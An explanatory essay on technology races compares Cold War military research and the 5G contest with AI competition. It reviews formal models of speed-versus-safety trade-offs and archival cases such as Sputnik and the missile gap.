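# Technology races and military potential: Cold War research, 5G and the comparison with AI

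## What a technology race is and why military use matters

A technology race is a contest in which rivals spend to reach or improve a technology because they think being behind would seriously harm them. The American and Soviet race to land people on the Moon in the 1960s is a familiar example. Governments have also competed, or said they were competing, over warships, missiles, computers, 5G mobile networks and now artificial intelligence (AI). The state in front is the leader and the state behind it is the laggard, although in many races neither government knew for certain which it was. Prestige and profit can drive a race on their own, but most races also involve the military argument that a rival that gets the technology first might turn it into weapons.

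Two of these episodes, American and Soviet research during the Cold War and the contest over 5G, are far enough along to study, and both serve as precedents in the debate about AI. How useful they are as precedents depends partly on what kind of race each was.

### The terms

An arms race is a build-up of military power by rivals, each responding to the other. The political scientist Samuel Huntington (1987) treated this response as essential in *Arms Races*, a 1958 essay later reprinted by the Federation of American Scientists. His list of thirteen races includes the Anglo-German naval race of 1898 to 1912 but leaves out the American naval build-up of the 1880s and 1890s, because the United States enlarged its navy without apparent regard to any other fleet. In this pattern, usually called action and reaction, a state speeds up or slows down its programme according to what its government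 believes about the rival's.

People have spoken of arms races since the 1850s, but according to the encyclopedia entry *Arms Race*, it was only after the First World War that politicians and the public began to see them as a disease of international politics that might make war inevitable.

A general-purpose technology keeps improving, spreads to many sectors and prompts further inventions there. Electricity is the textbook example, and the National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) also lists steam engines, semiconductors and the internet. Such technologies are nearly always dual-use, with both civilian and military uses. The Global Positioning System, for example, now guides drivers, but the American armed forces were developing it in the early 1970s. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *World Armaments and Disarmament* (1974) noted that one expected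 benefit was greater accuracy for missiles fired from submarines.

Military potential is the military advantage that people expect from a technology, whether or not it ever arrives. The Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's 1983 plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, had great military potential because a working shield would have made the Soviet arsenal much less valuable. The United States never built one, but the prospect was enough to make the plan part of its rivalry with the Soviet Union.

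### More weapons or newer ones

Huntington distinguished quantitative arms races, in which states add more of the forces they already have, from qualitative ones, in which they replace those forces with something better. Between 1871 and 1914, the French and German armies competed mainly in numbers. Germany added 25,000 men in 1880, citing reforms abroad, and another 20,000 in 1890 after France had widened conscription. A country in a quantitative race must decide how much of its people and income to devote to the armed forces, while the pressing question in a qualitative race is how soon to replace the old weapon with the new one.

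Huntington's best example of the second question is the dreadnought, a battleship that carried only big guns. When Admiral John Fisher proposed in 1904 that Britain build one, the new ship was going to make existing battleships obsolete, and Britain owned most of them. One British naval expert later estimated that Britain had to write off seventy-five warships and Germany only twenty-eight. By 1908 Britain had 63 of the older battleships to Germany's 26, but it had authorised only 12 dreadnoughts to Germany's 9. Huntington still thought Fisher was right, because the United States and Germany were already moving towards the same design, and Germany never got beyond 64 per cent of British strength in the new class. A leading country may therefore have to introduce an innovation first even when it has good reason to dislike it.

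He likened a quantitative race to a marathon and a qualitative one to a series of hundred-yard dashes, each from a new starting line. Since the laggard gets a new chance with every dash, he expected qualitative races to move rivals towards equality and to end in war less often. His own list gives this some support. Under the classification printed with the 1987 version, six of the twelve finished races were purely quantitative, and four of those ended in war, compared with one of the six that had a qualitative element. But those five races ended in only two wars, one in the First World War and four in the Second, so they are hardly independent cases.

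Huntington also held that qualitative races are cheap. British naval spending fell from about £12.8 million in 1859 to under £11 million in 1867, as ironclads replaced wooden ships. This was not true after 1945. SIPRI found that world military spending had tripled by the early 1970s, largely because each generation of weapons cost more to develop, build and run than the one before. Huntington had allowed an exception for states that keep their old weapons alongside the new, roughly as the superpowers did with bombers, land-based missiles and submarines.

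A general-purpose technology does not fit neatly into either class. James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, objects to the phrase "AI arms race", arguing that AI is software and not a weapon, that dozens of private firms develop it for profit, and that there is no agreed way to tell who is ahead. Battleships were easy to count, but an analyst comparing countries on AI can choose researchers, investment, chips or business adoption as the measure, depending on which conclusion they prefer. A telephone company buying 5G equipment, or a bank paying for an AI model, also often matters more to the seller than an army does. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) suggests that the metaphor survives because the leading American and Chinese firms are in something close to a zero-sum fight for market share, and people are tempted to project that fight onto the firms'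 countries.

These are fair objections to the label, but they do not keep such technologies out of arms races. Steam is on the National Science Board's list, and it was also behind the first race on Huntington's. In 1850 France launched the *Napoléon*, a 92-gun steamship that outclassed anything in the British fleet. By 1858 each navy had 29 steam ships of the line, although Britain still led by 35 to 10 in sailing ones. British industry then outbuilt the French, and by 1861 Britain led in steam by 53 to 35. The two navies were racing to build steam warships, one military application of the steam engine, while the engine itself kept spreading through mills and railways with no clear end point. The same distinction applies to the newer cases. A contest to field a particular weapon that uses AI could be a qualitative arms race in Huntington's sense, but a contest to have the better AI industry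 is not.

### Research becomes part of the rivalry

SIPRI estimates that between the world wars the major powers spent less than 1 per cent of their military budgets on science and technology. The Second World War changed their view of what research could do, and by the late 1950s the share had reached 10 to 15 per cent. For most of the Cold War it was between about 11 and 13 per cent. American spending on military research rose from about $30 million in 1939 to $3 billion in 1955. Prices roughly doubled over those years, so the real increase was about fiftyfold.

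Weapons research drew on a small pool of people and laboratories, and in the early 1970s it was still the largest single objective of the world's research and development, according to SIPRI's *Resources Devoted to Military Research and Development* (1972). Mary Acland-Hood, in a chapter of SIPRI's *World Armaments and Disarmament* (1984), put world spending on it in 1983 at around $60 billion. That was about a tenth of all military spending but probably a quarter of all spending on research and development, and the work occupied almost as high a proportion of research scientists and engineers.

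It was also very concentrated. The United States and the Soviet Union accounted for roughly half of the world's military spending and, in the early 1980s, for about 80 per cent of its military research. The research figure is uncertain because estimates of Soviet spending "vary wildly", as Acland-Hood warned. She assumed a Soviet share of between a third and two-fifths of the world total. The American figures are more reliable. Research took 14.5 per cent of United States military spending in the early 1960s and, on provisional figures, 11.8 per cent in 1983.

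Eric Arnett, in *Military research and development*, estimated that by the mid-1990s world spending on military R&D had fallen by 50 to 55 per cent in real terms from its 1987 level, mostly because spending collapsed in the countries of the former Warsaw Treaty Organization, the Soviet-led alliance. Arnett (1998) also found that the military share of government and national research had returned to its 1983 level or lower in most cases, although many people had feared that the build-up of the 1980s would militarise science permanently.

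### How military potential feeds a race

Fear of a surprise can start a race before anyone has a weapon. A new missile or fighter could take up to ten years to reach mass production, so planners had to act on guesses about what the rival might have a decade later. SIPRI pointed out that the range of conceivable threats has no limit, and that there is a case for a programme against nearly every one. Huntington thought the fear of a decisive breakthrough had little basis, because separate laboratories working on the same problem tend to reach the same answer at about the same time, and slow production lets the second state catch up before the first can benefit from its lead. The Soviet Union exploded an atomic bomb four years after the United States and, by his count, a hydrogen weapon only ten months after. His naval history is less reassuring, since France had parity or better in ironclads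 from 1860 to 1865, and a war could have started in those five years.

Governments also tend to spend more on a technology when they see a possible military use for it. Congress gave the United States Air Force an extra $900 million in 1956 after reports of Soviet aircraft production that later looked much exaggerated. People soon find other reasons to defend this kind of spending. SIPRI described American politicians who judged a weapon by the jobs it would bring to their districts, and governments that kept starting new projects to keep skilled design teams together. Lewis, in his CEPA article, takes the more cynical view that declarations of an arms race are usually rhetoric, often meant to secure more spending. Race framing, which means describing a technology policy as a contest that a country must win, can therefore cause the spending as well as describe it.

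Secrecy makes both the fear and the budget requests hard to check. In 1914 German officers believed the French army had 121,000 more men than their own, while French officers believed the German army was larger by 134,000. In 1909 Britain authorised four extra dreadnoughts because of a suspicion about German shipyards that proved groundless. The American alarm over a "missile gap" after the Soviet satellite Sputnik was a similar panic. Total secrecy would not cause such panics, since a government that knows nothing has nothing to react to. Huntington regarded some information, however fragmentary, as a precondition of any arms race.

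Dual-use technology makes it harder for states to tell whether a rival is putting a technology to military use. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree and that this creates a dilemma for states trying to cooperate. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but a data centre looks much the same from above whether it serves businesses or armed forces.

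Scholars disagree about how far action and reaction can explain an arms build-up. The strategist Colin Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, suspected that the concept was "mainly metaphor". He argued that Soviet weapons programmes followed the five-year planning cycle. In his view, the Soviet Union responded to the overall size of the American effort and to the tactical details of particular weapons, but seldom answered one major programme with another. Gray was a critic of arms control, but SIPRI, which was committed to disarmament, had also concluded that action and reaction was at best a partial explanation, because each superpower was by then exploiting whatever its own technology made possible. If they were right, cancelling a single weapon would do little to slow the other side.

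### Dates, 1939 to 2026

- **1939:** The United States spends about $30 million on military research.
- **1945:** The United States builds and uses the first atomic bombs.
- **1949:** The Soviet Union tests an atomic bomb of its own.
- **1957:** The Soviet Union launches Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.
- **1970:** The United States begins to deploy missiles whose several warheads can strike separate targets.
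- **1972:** The two superpowers sign the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limits missile defences.
- **1983:** Reagan announces the Strategic Defense Initiative.
- **1991:** The Soviet Union dissolves.
- **2019:** Commercial 5G networks open in South Korea and the United States, and Washington restricts exports to the Chinese equipment maker Huawei.
- **2022:** The United States restricts sales of advanced chips and chip-making tools to China.
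- **2026:** The Bennett School argues that the arms-race metaphor is distorting governments' AI strategies.

### The kinds of evidence

Evidence on these races is spread across several disciplines, and a method that suits one question is often useless for another. For instance, a declassified memorandum can show what a president feared, but not whether the resulting research made the country richer.

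| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Formal models | How would calculating rivals change their effort as the gap between leader and laggard changes, or as a small lead comes to matter more? |
| Archives | What did governments believe about a rival's lead, and what did they do about it? |
| Institutional history | How did the United States and the Soviet Union organise research, and what did each get from it? |
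| Statistics | How much invention and growth followed military research, and did public money draw in private money or displace it? |
| Long-run comparison | How fast did earlier general-purpose technologies spread through economies and armies, and which countries gained? |
| Public statements | Who called 5G a race, and what were they asking for? |
| Deployment records | Who built 5G networks, and what have people done with them? |
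| Argument by analogy | Which lessons from the earlier cases fit AI? |

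## Formal models of military technology races

Huntington expected the laggard in a qualitative arms race to catch up, because every new weapon gives it a fresh start. But catching up costs money, and the laggard may not think it worthwhile. Formal models are a way to work out whether it is. The modeller writes down what each rival can do and what it stands to gain or lose, then looks for an equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither rival would do better by changing only its own. This method lets anyone see which assumption produces a result. However, it cannot show that a government ever reasoned this way, and the numbers assigned to gains and losses are meaningful only relative to one another.

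### A race in which second place still counts

In Vally Koubi's 1999 model, two states try to develop the same new weapon. Koubi compared the model with the history of American and Soviet missiles and missile defences. Development has three stages, from a programme that has barely begun to a finished weapon. In each period, a state chooses an effort, p, which is its chance of completing its current stage. A state can therefore spend heavily without advancing. The cost rises steeply with p. If it is 4p³, for instance, doubling the chance of success multiplies the cost by eight.

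A state suffers a loss, R, in every period in which it is behind. R can represent concessions to a better-armed rival or simply the danger of facing one. The state that is behind may also be able to imitate the leader. There is no single prize to win, since a state that finishes second stops incurring R, although it does not recover what it has already lost.

In Koubi's benchmark case, effort depends on position as follows. The last column shows what each effort would cost per period at 4p³.

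| Position in the race | Effort (p) | Cost at 4p³ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither ahead at the start | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Leading | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Tied near the end | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Behind | 0.62 to 0.63 | 0.95 to 1.00 |

The laggard tries hardest, spending more than twice as much as the leader at this cost, because it is already suffering a loss that only progress will end. The leader is spending to prevent a loss that may never come, and if it fails to advance in one period, it will probably still be level or ahead in the next. A tie near the end is more worrying than a lead, since one success by the rival would put a state behind. At the start, neither side is losing anything yet and the finished weapon is some way off, so both can go slowly.

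The easiest case to work by hand is one in which a state is one stage short of the weapon and its rival has already finished. Assuming no imitation or learning from earlier work, and equal weight on future and present losses, the state spends 4p³ on research and loses R in each period. Its chance of success in each period is p, so it needs 1/p periods on average. The expected total of spending and losses is therefore (4p³ + R)/p = 4p² + R/p. A higher p increases total research spending, the first term, and reduces accumulated losses, the second. The total is lowest where 8p = R/p², or 8p³ = R.

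A more frightening weapon makes this kind of race much more expensive but only a little faster. If the loss per period, R, rises from 1.5 to 2.5, p rises from 0.57 to 0.68. The state always spends half of R per period, because 4p³ is half of 8p³, so its spending rises from 0.75 to 1.25, or by about 70 per cent. Its chance of success in any period improves by less than a fifth, and the average wait falls only from about 1.75 periods to 1.5.

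The chance to imitate usually weakens the laggard's motive to do research. Suppose that R is 2, which gives an effort of 0.63, and that the laggard also has a one-in-five chance in each period of copying the finished weapon for free. Its best effort drops to about 0.53, because copying might make some of its research unnecessary. This assumes that a state can copy without doing research of its own. If it needs skilled laboratories to understand what it has stolen or bought, the chance to imitate could be a reason to spend more on research.

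A race may never start. If being behind does a state no harm, R is zero and so is the best effort. Two states can also stay idle when R is large, if a lead is valuable only as protection against falling behind. Neither has a reason to begin while the other does nothing, but either would begin at once if it thought the other was about to. Suspicion alone can then start the race, which fits the false alarms over German dreadnoughts and Soviet missiles. Very easy imitation can also keep both states idle, because each loses little by waiting for the other to pay for the research.

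This changes if the winner can use its new weapon, or the threat of it, to stop the rival's programme by force. The loser then gives up, because any money it spends after losing buys nothing. A state that is falling behind during the race also has less reason to keep trying, because its later efforts will matter only if it finishes first. The United States did not use its four-year monopoly of the atomic bomb to halt Soviet work, so finishing second still had value at least in that case.

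### Why patent races come out the other way

Economists had already studied similar contests between firms, in which the leader usually tries harder. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) analyses a two-stage patent race in which the leader does research more intensively than the follower, and both speed up if the follower draws level. The result differs from Koubi's because a patent goes only to whoever finishes first, so a follower with two stages left gains from its research only if it completes both before the leader completes one. Once the leader has the patent, the follower's best effort is zero, whereas a state in the same position in Koubi's model chooses 0.63 when R is 2.

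A winner-takes-all race can even be decided almost at the start. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) gives examples in which a tiny head start keeps out a competitor that would have had some chance of winning. The competitor stays out because it knows the leader would respond to any challenge by staying just ahead. Competition returns if the follower can leapfrog the leader, overtaking it without first drawing level. A country that is behind in a military race might hope to leapfrog through a breakthrough, but in Koubi's model it has a reason to keep going even without that hope.

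People seem to behave as the patent models imply when the rules resemble a patent race. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, randomly paired anonymous players invested most when tied, less when leading and least when following. Players also invested more after a round in which they had benefited from spillovers, meaning research results that reach someone who did not pay for them. This is some evidence that imitation and effort can coexist.

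Trailing firms do not always behave like the followers in a patent race. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, studied makers of computer disk drives and found that the firms trailing the leader innovated more. They may have behaved more like Koubi's states because a firm that is second to bring out a better drive can still sell it. If so, the important distinction is whether finishing second is worthless, and both kinds of race can occur in commerce or in war. A concern with relative position does not by itself make the laggard work harder. In a model of innovation that Rasmusen had earlier called a race for relative position, the leader still exerts more effort than the follower.

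### When speed costs safety

In Koubi's model, states move faster by spending more money. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines a race in which states move faster by taking fewer safety precautions while developing a technology dangerous enough to cause a disaster that harms everyone.

Each of two states begins with a research capability, x, which depends on things it cannot change quickly, such as the size of its economy. It then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow the work, so its performance in the race is capability minus safety, k = x − s. A logistic function, an S-shaped curve, turns the difference in performance into a chance of winning. The first state wins with probability

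1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂))).

Here m is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52 per cent of the time if m is 1, 73 per cent if m is 10 and more than 99 per cent if m is 50. A low m suits an early stage of research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and a high m suits a later stage, when the remaining steps are clear and the better-equipped team will almost certainly complete them first.

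The winner then deploys the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A successful winner gets 1, a disaster gives both states 0, and a state whose rival wins safely gets 1 minus the enmity between them. If enmity is 0.1, the loser still gets 0.9, so states have little reason to take risks to win, but if enmity is 0.9, the loser gets 0.1, which is hardly better than a disaster.

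Decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting safety does more to improve a state's chances of winning. When m is close to zero, dropping precautions barely improves those chances, so both states choose full safety. When m is very large, even a tiny gain in performance can settle the race.

In the limiting case, the better performer always wins. If each state can also see the other's capability, the laggard will cut safety until winning with its own unsafe version is worth no more to it than losing to the leader's safer one. The leader must then cut its own safety just enough to stay ahead. Its safety level therefore equals its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, a leader that is 0.45 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50 per cent chance of disaster. A leader that is only 0.09 ahead chooses 0.1, which raises the chance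 to 90 per cent. A leader that is at least 0.9 ahead can take every precaution and still win.

A close race is therefore more dangerous when everyone can see that it is close. When the gap is large, secrecy is a danger, because a weak state that knows only its own capability suspects that it is behind and cuts corners, even if its rival is too far ahead for this to help. If capabilities were public, the weak state would see the gap and compete less.

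Which effect is greater depends on decisiveness (m). In a simulation with enmity at 0.9 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge when m was above 6, and safer when it was below. The value of 6 is specific to that simulation and can't be applied to real races, but the reason for the reversal is more general. As luck comes to matter more, two visibly equal rivals gain less from cutting corners and quickly become more careful, while a weak state in a secret race changes its behaviour more slowly. A race in which neither state knows even its own capability is at least as safe as one with private knowledge, and often safer, because neither state can tell whether recklessness would help it.

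In models of quantitative arms races, better information about a rival's strength tends to reduce the risk of war. Emery-Xu and colleagues found the same benefit in races for new technologies, but only while the outcome remains fairly uncertain.

The danger also grows if the loser's work can cause a disaster, as it could if both sides must run risky tests. Each state's precautions then hold back only that state but benefit both. When neither state knows its capability and enmity is 0.9, making the loser responsible for half the risk lowers the safety level both choose by 45 per cent, unless they were already choosing the maximum.

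Historical evidence for the effect of decisiveness is suggestive but thin. Nobody can measure m, so Emery-Xu and colleagues inferred it from how confident scientists and officials sounded. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed, and the Americans soon spent far more and pressed ahead despite the physicist Edward Teller's fear that a test could ignite the atmosphere. But the United States had also entered the war against Germany in December 1941, so enmity and decisiveness rose together and their effects cannot be separated in this case.

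*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about uncertainty using different payoffs. In its model, two states can either pause or race towards a form of AI far beyond human ability, at an assumed 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe can be worse than losing to the rival, however bitter the rivalry. Pausing is rational under a wider range of conditions when it is less certain that such AI is possible, because racing may gain nothing. In one case, the leader's best choice is to pause, while the laggard takes the opportunity to race.

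### When a laggard deploys early

In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a state makes one decision about safety and has no option to wait until it knows more. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets states wait. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, with a fixed chance of moving up in each period. Each period, it can hold back or deploy the technology, and if it deploys, it can choose a less capable version than its knowledge allows. Deploying the most capable version it can carries the full risk of disaster, while deploying a version one level below its knowledge carries a smaller risk. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and runs no risk. The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is minus the enmity parameter, and both states receive -1 if there is a disaster. Since enmity is always below 1, each state would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

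A laggard at level 1 facing a leader at level 2 can wait, in which case the leader will probably win, or it can deploy a crude version that may win the race or cause the disaster. It deploys only if two conditions hold: enmity is so high that it could not live with defeat, and the crude version has a reasonable chance of working.

Such a laggard can become safer by catching up, so a tie can be safer than a gap. In one set of Stafford and colleagues' illustrative figures, a state using everything it knows has an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster at each attempt, while a state holding one level back has a 1 per cent chance. A laggard at level 1 has to accept the 11 per cent risk. If it reaches level 2, it can deploy something just as capable at the lower risk, and often does.

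Even tied rivals will wait to master the technology only if enmity is low. If both wait until one has mastered it, each can expect to win half the time, for an average payoff of minus half the enmity. Suppose that each attempt to deploy a cautious version has a 13 per cent chance of winning and a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Compared with waiting, a win raises the state's payoff by half the enmity, and a disaster lowers it by 1 minus half the enmity. The expected gain and loss are equal when enmity is about 0.14. Above that level, a state will deploy before it has mastered the technology, although it would still rather lose than cause a disaster.

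Making the technology safer does not always help, because it can tempt states to use it sooner. In another example, with enmity at 0.3, both sides deploy their most capable versions at every point in the race if doing so carries a risk below about 17 per cent. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard holds back. Above 20 per cent, the leader also holds back, and both deploy only cautious versions if they draw level. Cutting the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore end both states' restraint and raise the overall chance of disaster. This is less likely when enmity is higher, because the rivals are already using their most dangerous versions and any improvement in safety lowers the chance of disaster.

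Stafford and colleagues found that close races can be safer, while Emery-Xu and colleagues found that races are most dangerous when they are decisive and known to be close. The two results are compatible because the states in each model face different choices. A close race gives a state a reason to wait if it can learn by waiting, but a reason to cut more corners if it has to decide now. To use either result, a government would need to know which situation it was in and how much its rival feared losing.

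### One project, one finish line, one mind

The three main models all assume that rivals pursue a single project. Real states have several kinds of weapon, and a state that is behind in one can protect itself with another. In Koubi's equation, a substitute that cut the laggard's loss from 2 to 1 would reduce its effort from 0.63 to 0.50. Stafford and colleagues also expect most states to turn to other technologies before they ruin themselves over one. A laggard that slows down may therefore have found a better use for its money, and an analyst watching only the first weapon would mistake this for discouragement.

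The assumption of a known finish line is reasonable for an atomic bomb, because it either explodes or does not. In Koubi's model, the laggard can value its research because it knows what will end its losses. Stafford and colleagues say their assumptions about how the race ends are crucial. In their model, either side can win in any period, even from behind. If the race instead ended when a discouraged laggard gave up, they would expect the most corner-cutting around that point.

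*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can keep improving a technology indefinitely, rather than racing to a finish line. AI developers are the main example. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. A disaster that would harm both becomes possible once the leader's capability exceeds a safety threshold, which rises at its own steady rate. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader pauses to let safety catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can be an equilibrium, and the firms' expectations of each other determine which one occurs.

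In a simple version of the model, suppose that profits grow by 10 per cent a year when both firms advance at full speed, that safety advances at half that speed, and that the yearly chance of disaster is constant whenever the technology is ahead of safety. Racing together then adds 5 percentage points a year to profit growth, compared with keeping pace with safety. If the yearly risk is above 5 per cent, both firms would be better off keeping pace, though each might still race because it expects the other to.

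Restraint of this kind depends on seeing what the rival is doing. Fudenberg and Koh found that pacing is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its progress for a time, because it can build a larger lead before the other responds. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), a firm that stops can never restart, and the effect of transparency is less simple. When trust is moderate, speeding up detection can at first make things worse, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped before it stops too. Very fast detection makes it safe again to stop first. These results concern information about a rival's conduct, whereas Emery-Xu and colleagues studied information about its strength, so both could be right about the same race.

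The models also treat each state as a single actor that weighs costs and benefits for the whole country. Gray and SIPRI both doubted that the superpowers behaved like this, and when each side has several firms, it is unclear whose fear of losing should count. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competing firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a critical number of competitors, the firms race even though success has a negative expected value for them. A government might therefore want to slow down while its country's firms keep racing.

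By definition, a general-purpose technology has many uses and keeps improving, so it violates the first two assumptions, that there is a single project and a finish line. It usually violates the third as well, because firms in many sectors do much of the development for their own reasons.

With such a technology, a country can also gain from its rival's progress. *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) models a leader and a laggard with a technology that makes each country's workers more productive at everything, including making weapons. Each country consumes what it produces if there is peace, but in a conflict both countries' civilian output goes into a common pool, which they divide in proportion to their arms. A more productive laggard therefore adds more to the pool but is also a stronger opponent.

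In the extreme case where conflict is certain, a leader with 15 units of productive capacity ends up with 9 units of consumption if the laggard has 1 unit, which the laggard puts entirely into arms. If better technology raises the laggard's capacity to 5, the laggard still puts everything into arms, and the leader's consumption falls to 5. But if the laggard reaches 15, each country splits its capacity equally between arms and civilian goods, and the leader's consumption is 7.5. So the leader loses when a very poor rival improves a little and gains when a middling rival improves further. If peace is likely enough, even the first improvement need not hurt the leader.

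Camacho and colleagues concluded that a leader is more likely to block a transfer of technology when the gap is large, conflict is likely and the laggard is poor at absorbing the technology. Patents filed across borders between 1995 and 2018 fit this pattern. Where there was conflict, a wider technological gap or a laggard less able to absorb new technology, transfers from leaders to laggards were less frequent on average than transfers between other pairs of countries. The test is indirect because it uses patents as a proxy for technology transfer and sanctions as a proxy for conflict.

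## Archives on how states reacted to a rival's supposed lead

In the formal models, rivals respond to a gap they can see or reasonably estimate. Declassified records let historians check how well governments estimated such gaps, by comparing intelligence estimates and meeting minutes with what the rival was doing at the time. However, far more American than Soviet records are open, and even the American record has large omissions. The National Security Archive (2020), a research institute in Washington, noted that most of the documents on early American monitoring of Soviet missiles were still secret. Minutes also record only what officials were willing to say in front of colleagues, and some of those officials had budgets to defend.

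### The German atomic bomb

The scientists who pressed the United States to build an atomic bomb believed that Germany might build one first. They had good reason to, because German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938 and many of Europe's best physicists still worked in Germany. Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt in 1939, and in June 1942 Roosevelt approved full-scale construction, which became the Manhattan Project.

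In the same month Germany decided against such a programme, as Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl describe in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists working on the bomb thought a bomb would take three to four years, too late to affect the war. Germany also needed the labour and raw materials for other weapons. German physicists continued small-scale reactor research, but Germany did not build the huge plants that a bomb required.

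In late 1944, an American intelligence mission following the Allied armies captured physicists' papers in Strasbourg that showed Germany was nowhere near an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when he heard that the Germans had given up, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. The work did not slow down, and the United States used two bombs against Japan in August 1945, three months after Germany had surrendered.

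### Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. The National Security Archive counts the launch among the Soviet breakthroughs that American intelligence missed, but the minutes of the National Security Council (1957) for 10 October suggest otherwise. Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, told the meeting that the launch had not come as a surprise. He cited the agencies' estimate from a year earlier that the Soviet Union would be able to launch a satellite at any time after November 1957. Dulles had a reputation to protect, but the estimate was only a month out. American officials had misjudged Soviet long-range rocketry more seriously. Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, told the same meeting that it was more advanced than they had thought.

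Many people outside the government believed that a country able to launch a satellite could probably also hit the United States with a nuclear missile, according to the Eisenhower Library's *Sputnik and Space Race*. This was only partly right. The history *Eisenhower for Our Time* explains that the Soviet rocket had to be so powerful because Soviet engineers could not yet make light instruments or alloys. Their warheads were still too big for the nose cone, and their guidance systems were worse than American ones. The United States could have launched a satellite a year or more earlier with an army rocket, but the government had kept its satellite project separate so that it would not interfere with military missiles.

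President Eisenhower first responded by telling the council to stand by the existing satellite plan. Detlev Bronk, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, said he was greatly concerned to keep American scientists out of a race to do everything before the Russians. Another official, Arthur Larson, suggested that the United States try to achieve the next breakthrough first, perhaps a manned satellite or a journey to the Moon. Eisenhower answered that the country could not possibly try to outdo the Russians in every field.

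This position lasted about a month. On 7 November the council discussed the Gaither Report. Eisenhower had set up the committee that wrote it to study fallout shelters, but the committee went well beyond its instructions. The report warned that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy American bombers on the ground, and proposed raising the planned number of intercontinental missiles from 80 to 600, as part of a package costing an extra $3 billion to $5 billion a year for five years.

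A week later the armed services presented their budgets. The minutes of the National Security Council (1957) for 14 November show that they had to stay within a ceiling of $38 billion but could also list what else they wanted. These additional requests, together with a new pay plan, came to about $4.8 billion. The Army asked for $738 million to keep its troops in Europe and Korea, modernise faster and add 53,000 soldiers, none of which was an obvious response to a satellite launch. Eisenhower reminded the meeting that only two and a half years earlier the Joint Chiefs of Staff had told him $38 billion would be enough.

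The administration soon gave up the ceiling, which Time's *Spending Heads Higher* attributed to the two Sputniks launched by then. The defence budget rose by about $2 billion in response to Sputnik, the Gaither Report and Democratic attacks. Eisenhower thought the increase unnecessary, although it was less than half of what the services had requested. Time's *The Race to Come* pointed out that Congress had cut the defence budget by about $2 billion shortly before Sputnik. Members of that same Congress were now attacking Eisenhower for spending too little.

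Historians mostly think Eisenhower's restraint was justified, but they disagree about how alarmed the public was. Robert Divine criticised him for failing to calm an alarmed public. Yanek Mieczkowski argues that most Americans did not panic, and that politicians and journalists created the crisis, helped by a defence industry and scientists who saw a chance to get more money. If Mieczkowski is right, the extra $2 billion was a response to American critics at least as much as to the Soviet Union.

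### The missile gap

Sputnik made an existing worry about missiles much worse. Between 1957 and 1961, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States, a disparity the press called the missile gap. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter reprinted by Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history, traced the belief to an earlier false alarm about bombers. Intelligence officers had predicted 500 Soviet long-range bombers, which did not appear. According to Kaplan, Air Force analysts then changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number.

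The forecasts for the middle of 1961 fell every time the agencies revised them.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs in mid-1961 or soon after | Dissent |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Possibly 500 | |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers | Army and Navy: 50 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers | Air Force: about 50 |

By August 1958 there was already reason to doubt the forecast that the Soviet Union would soon deploy a hundred ICBMs, because American radar and other sensors had picked up only six Soviet tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, told Dulles that the CIA must be missing some. In Convair's experience a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready for service, so a country about to deploy a hundred must have done more than six. An investigation found no missing tests. Lanphier's reasoning then implied that the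 forecast was wrong, and over the following months Dulles and his staff came to agree. They kept a high forecast anyway because they had no alternative to replace it with.

American aircraft had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so analysts could not conclude from the lack of launch sites in the pictures that there were none. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), which contains a review written in 1968, states that analysts would have preferred to give no numbers. They gave them because military planners needed figures and the threat seemed too important to leave out.

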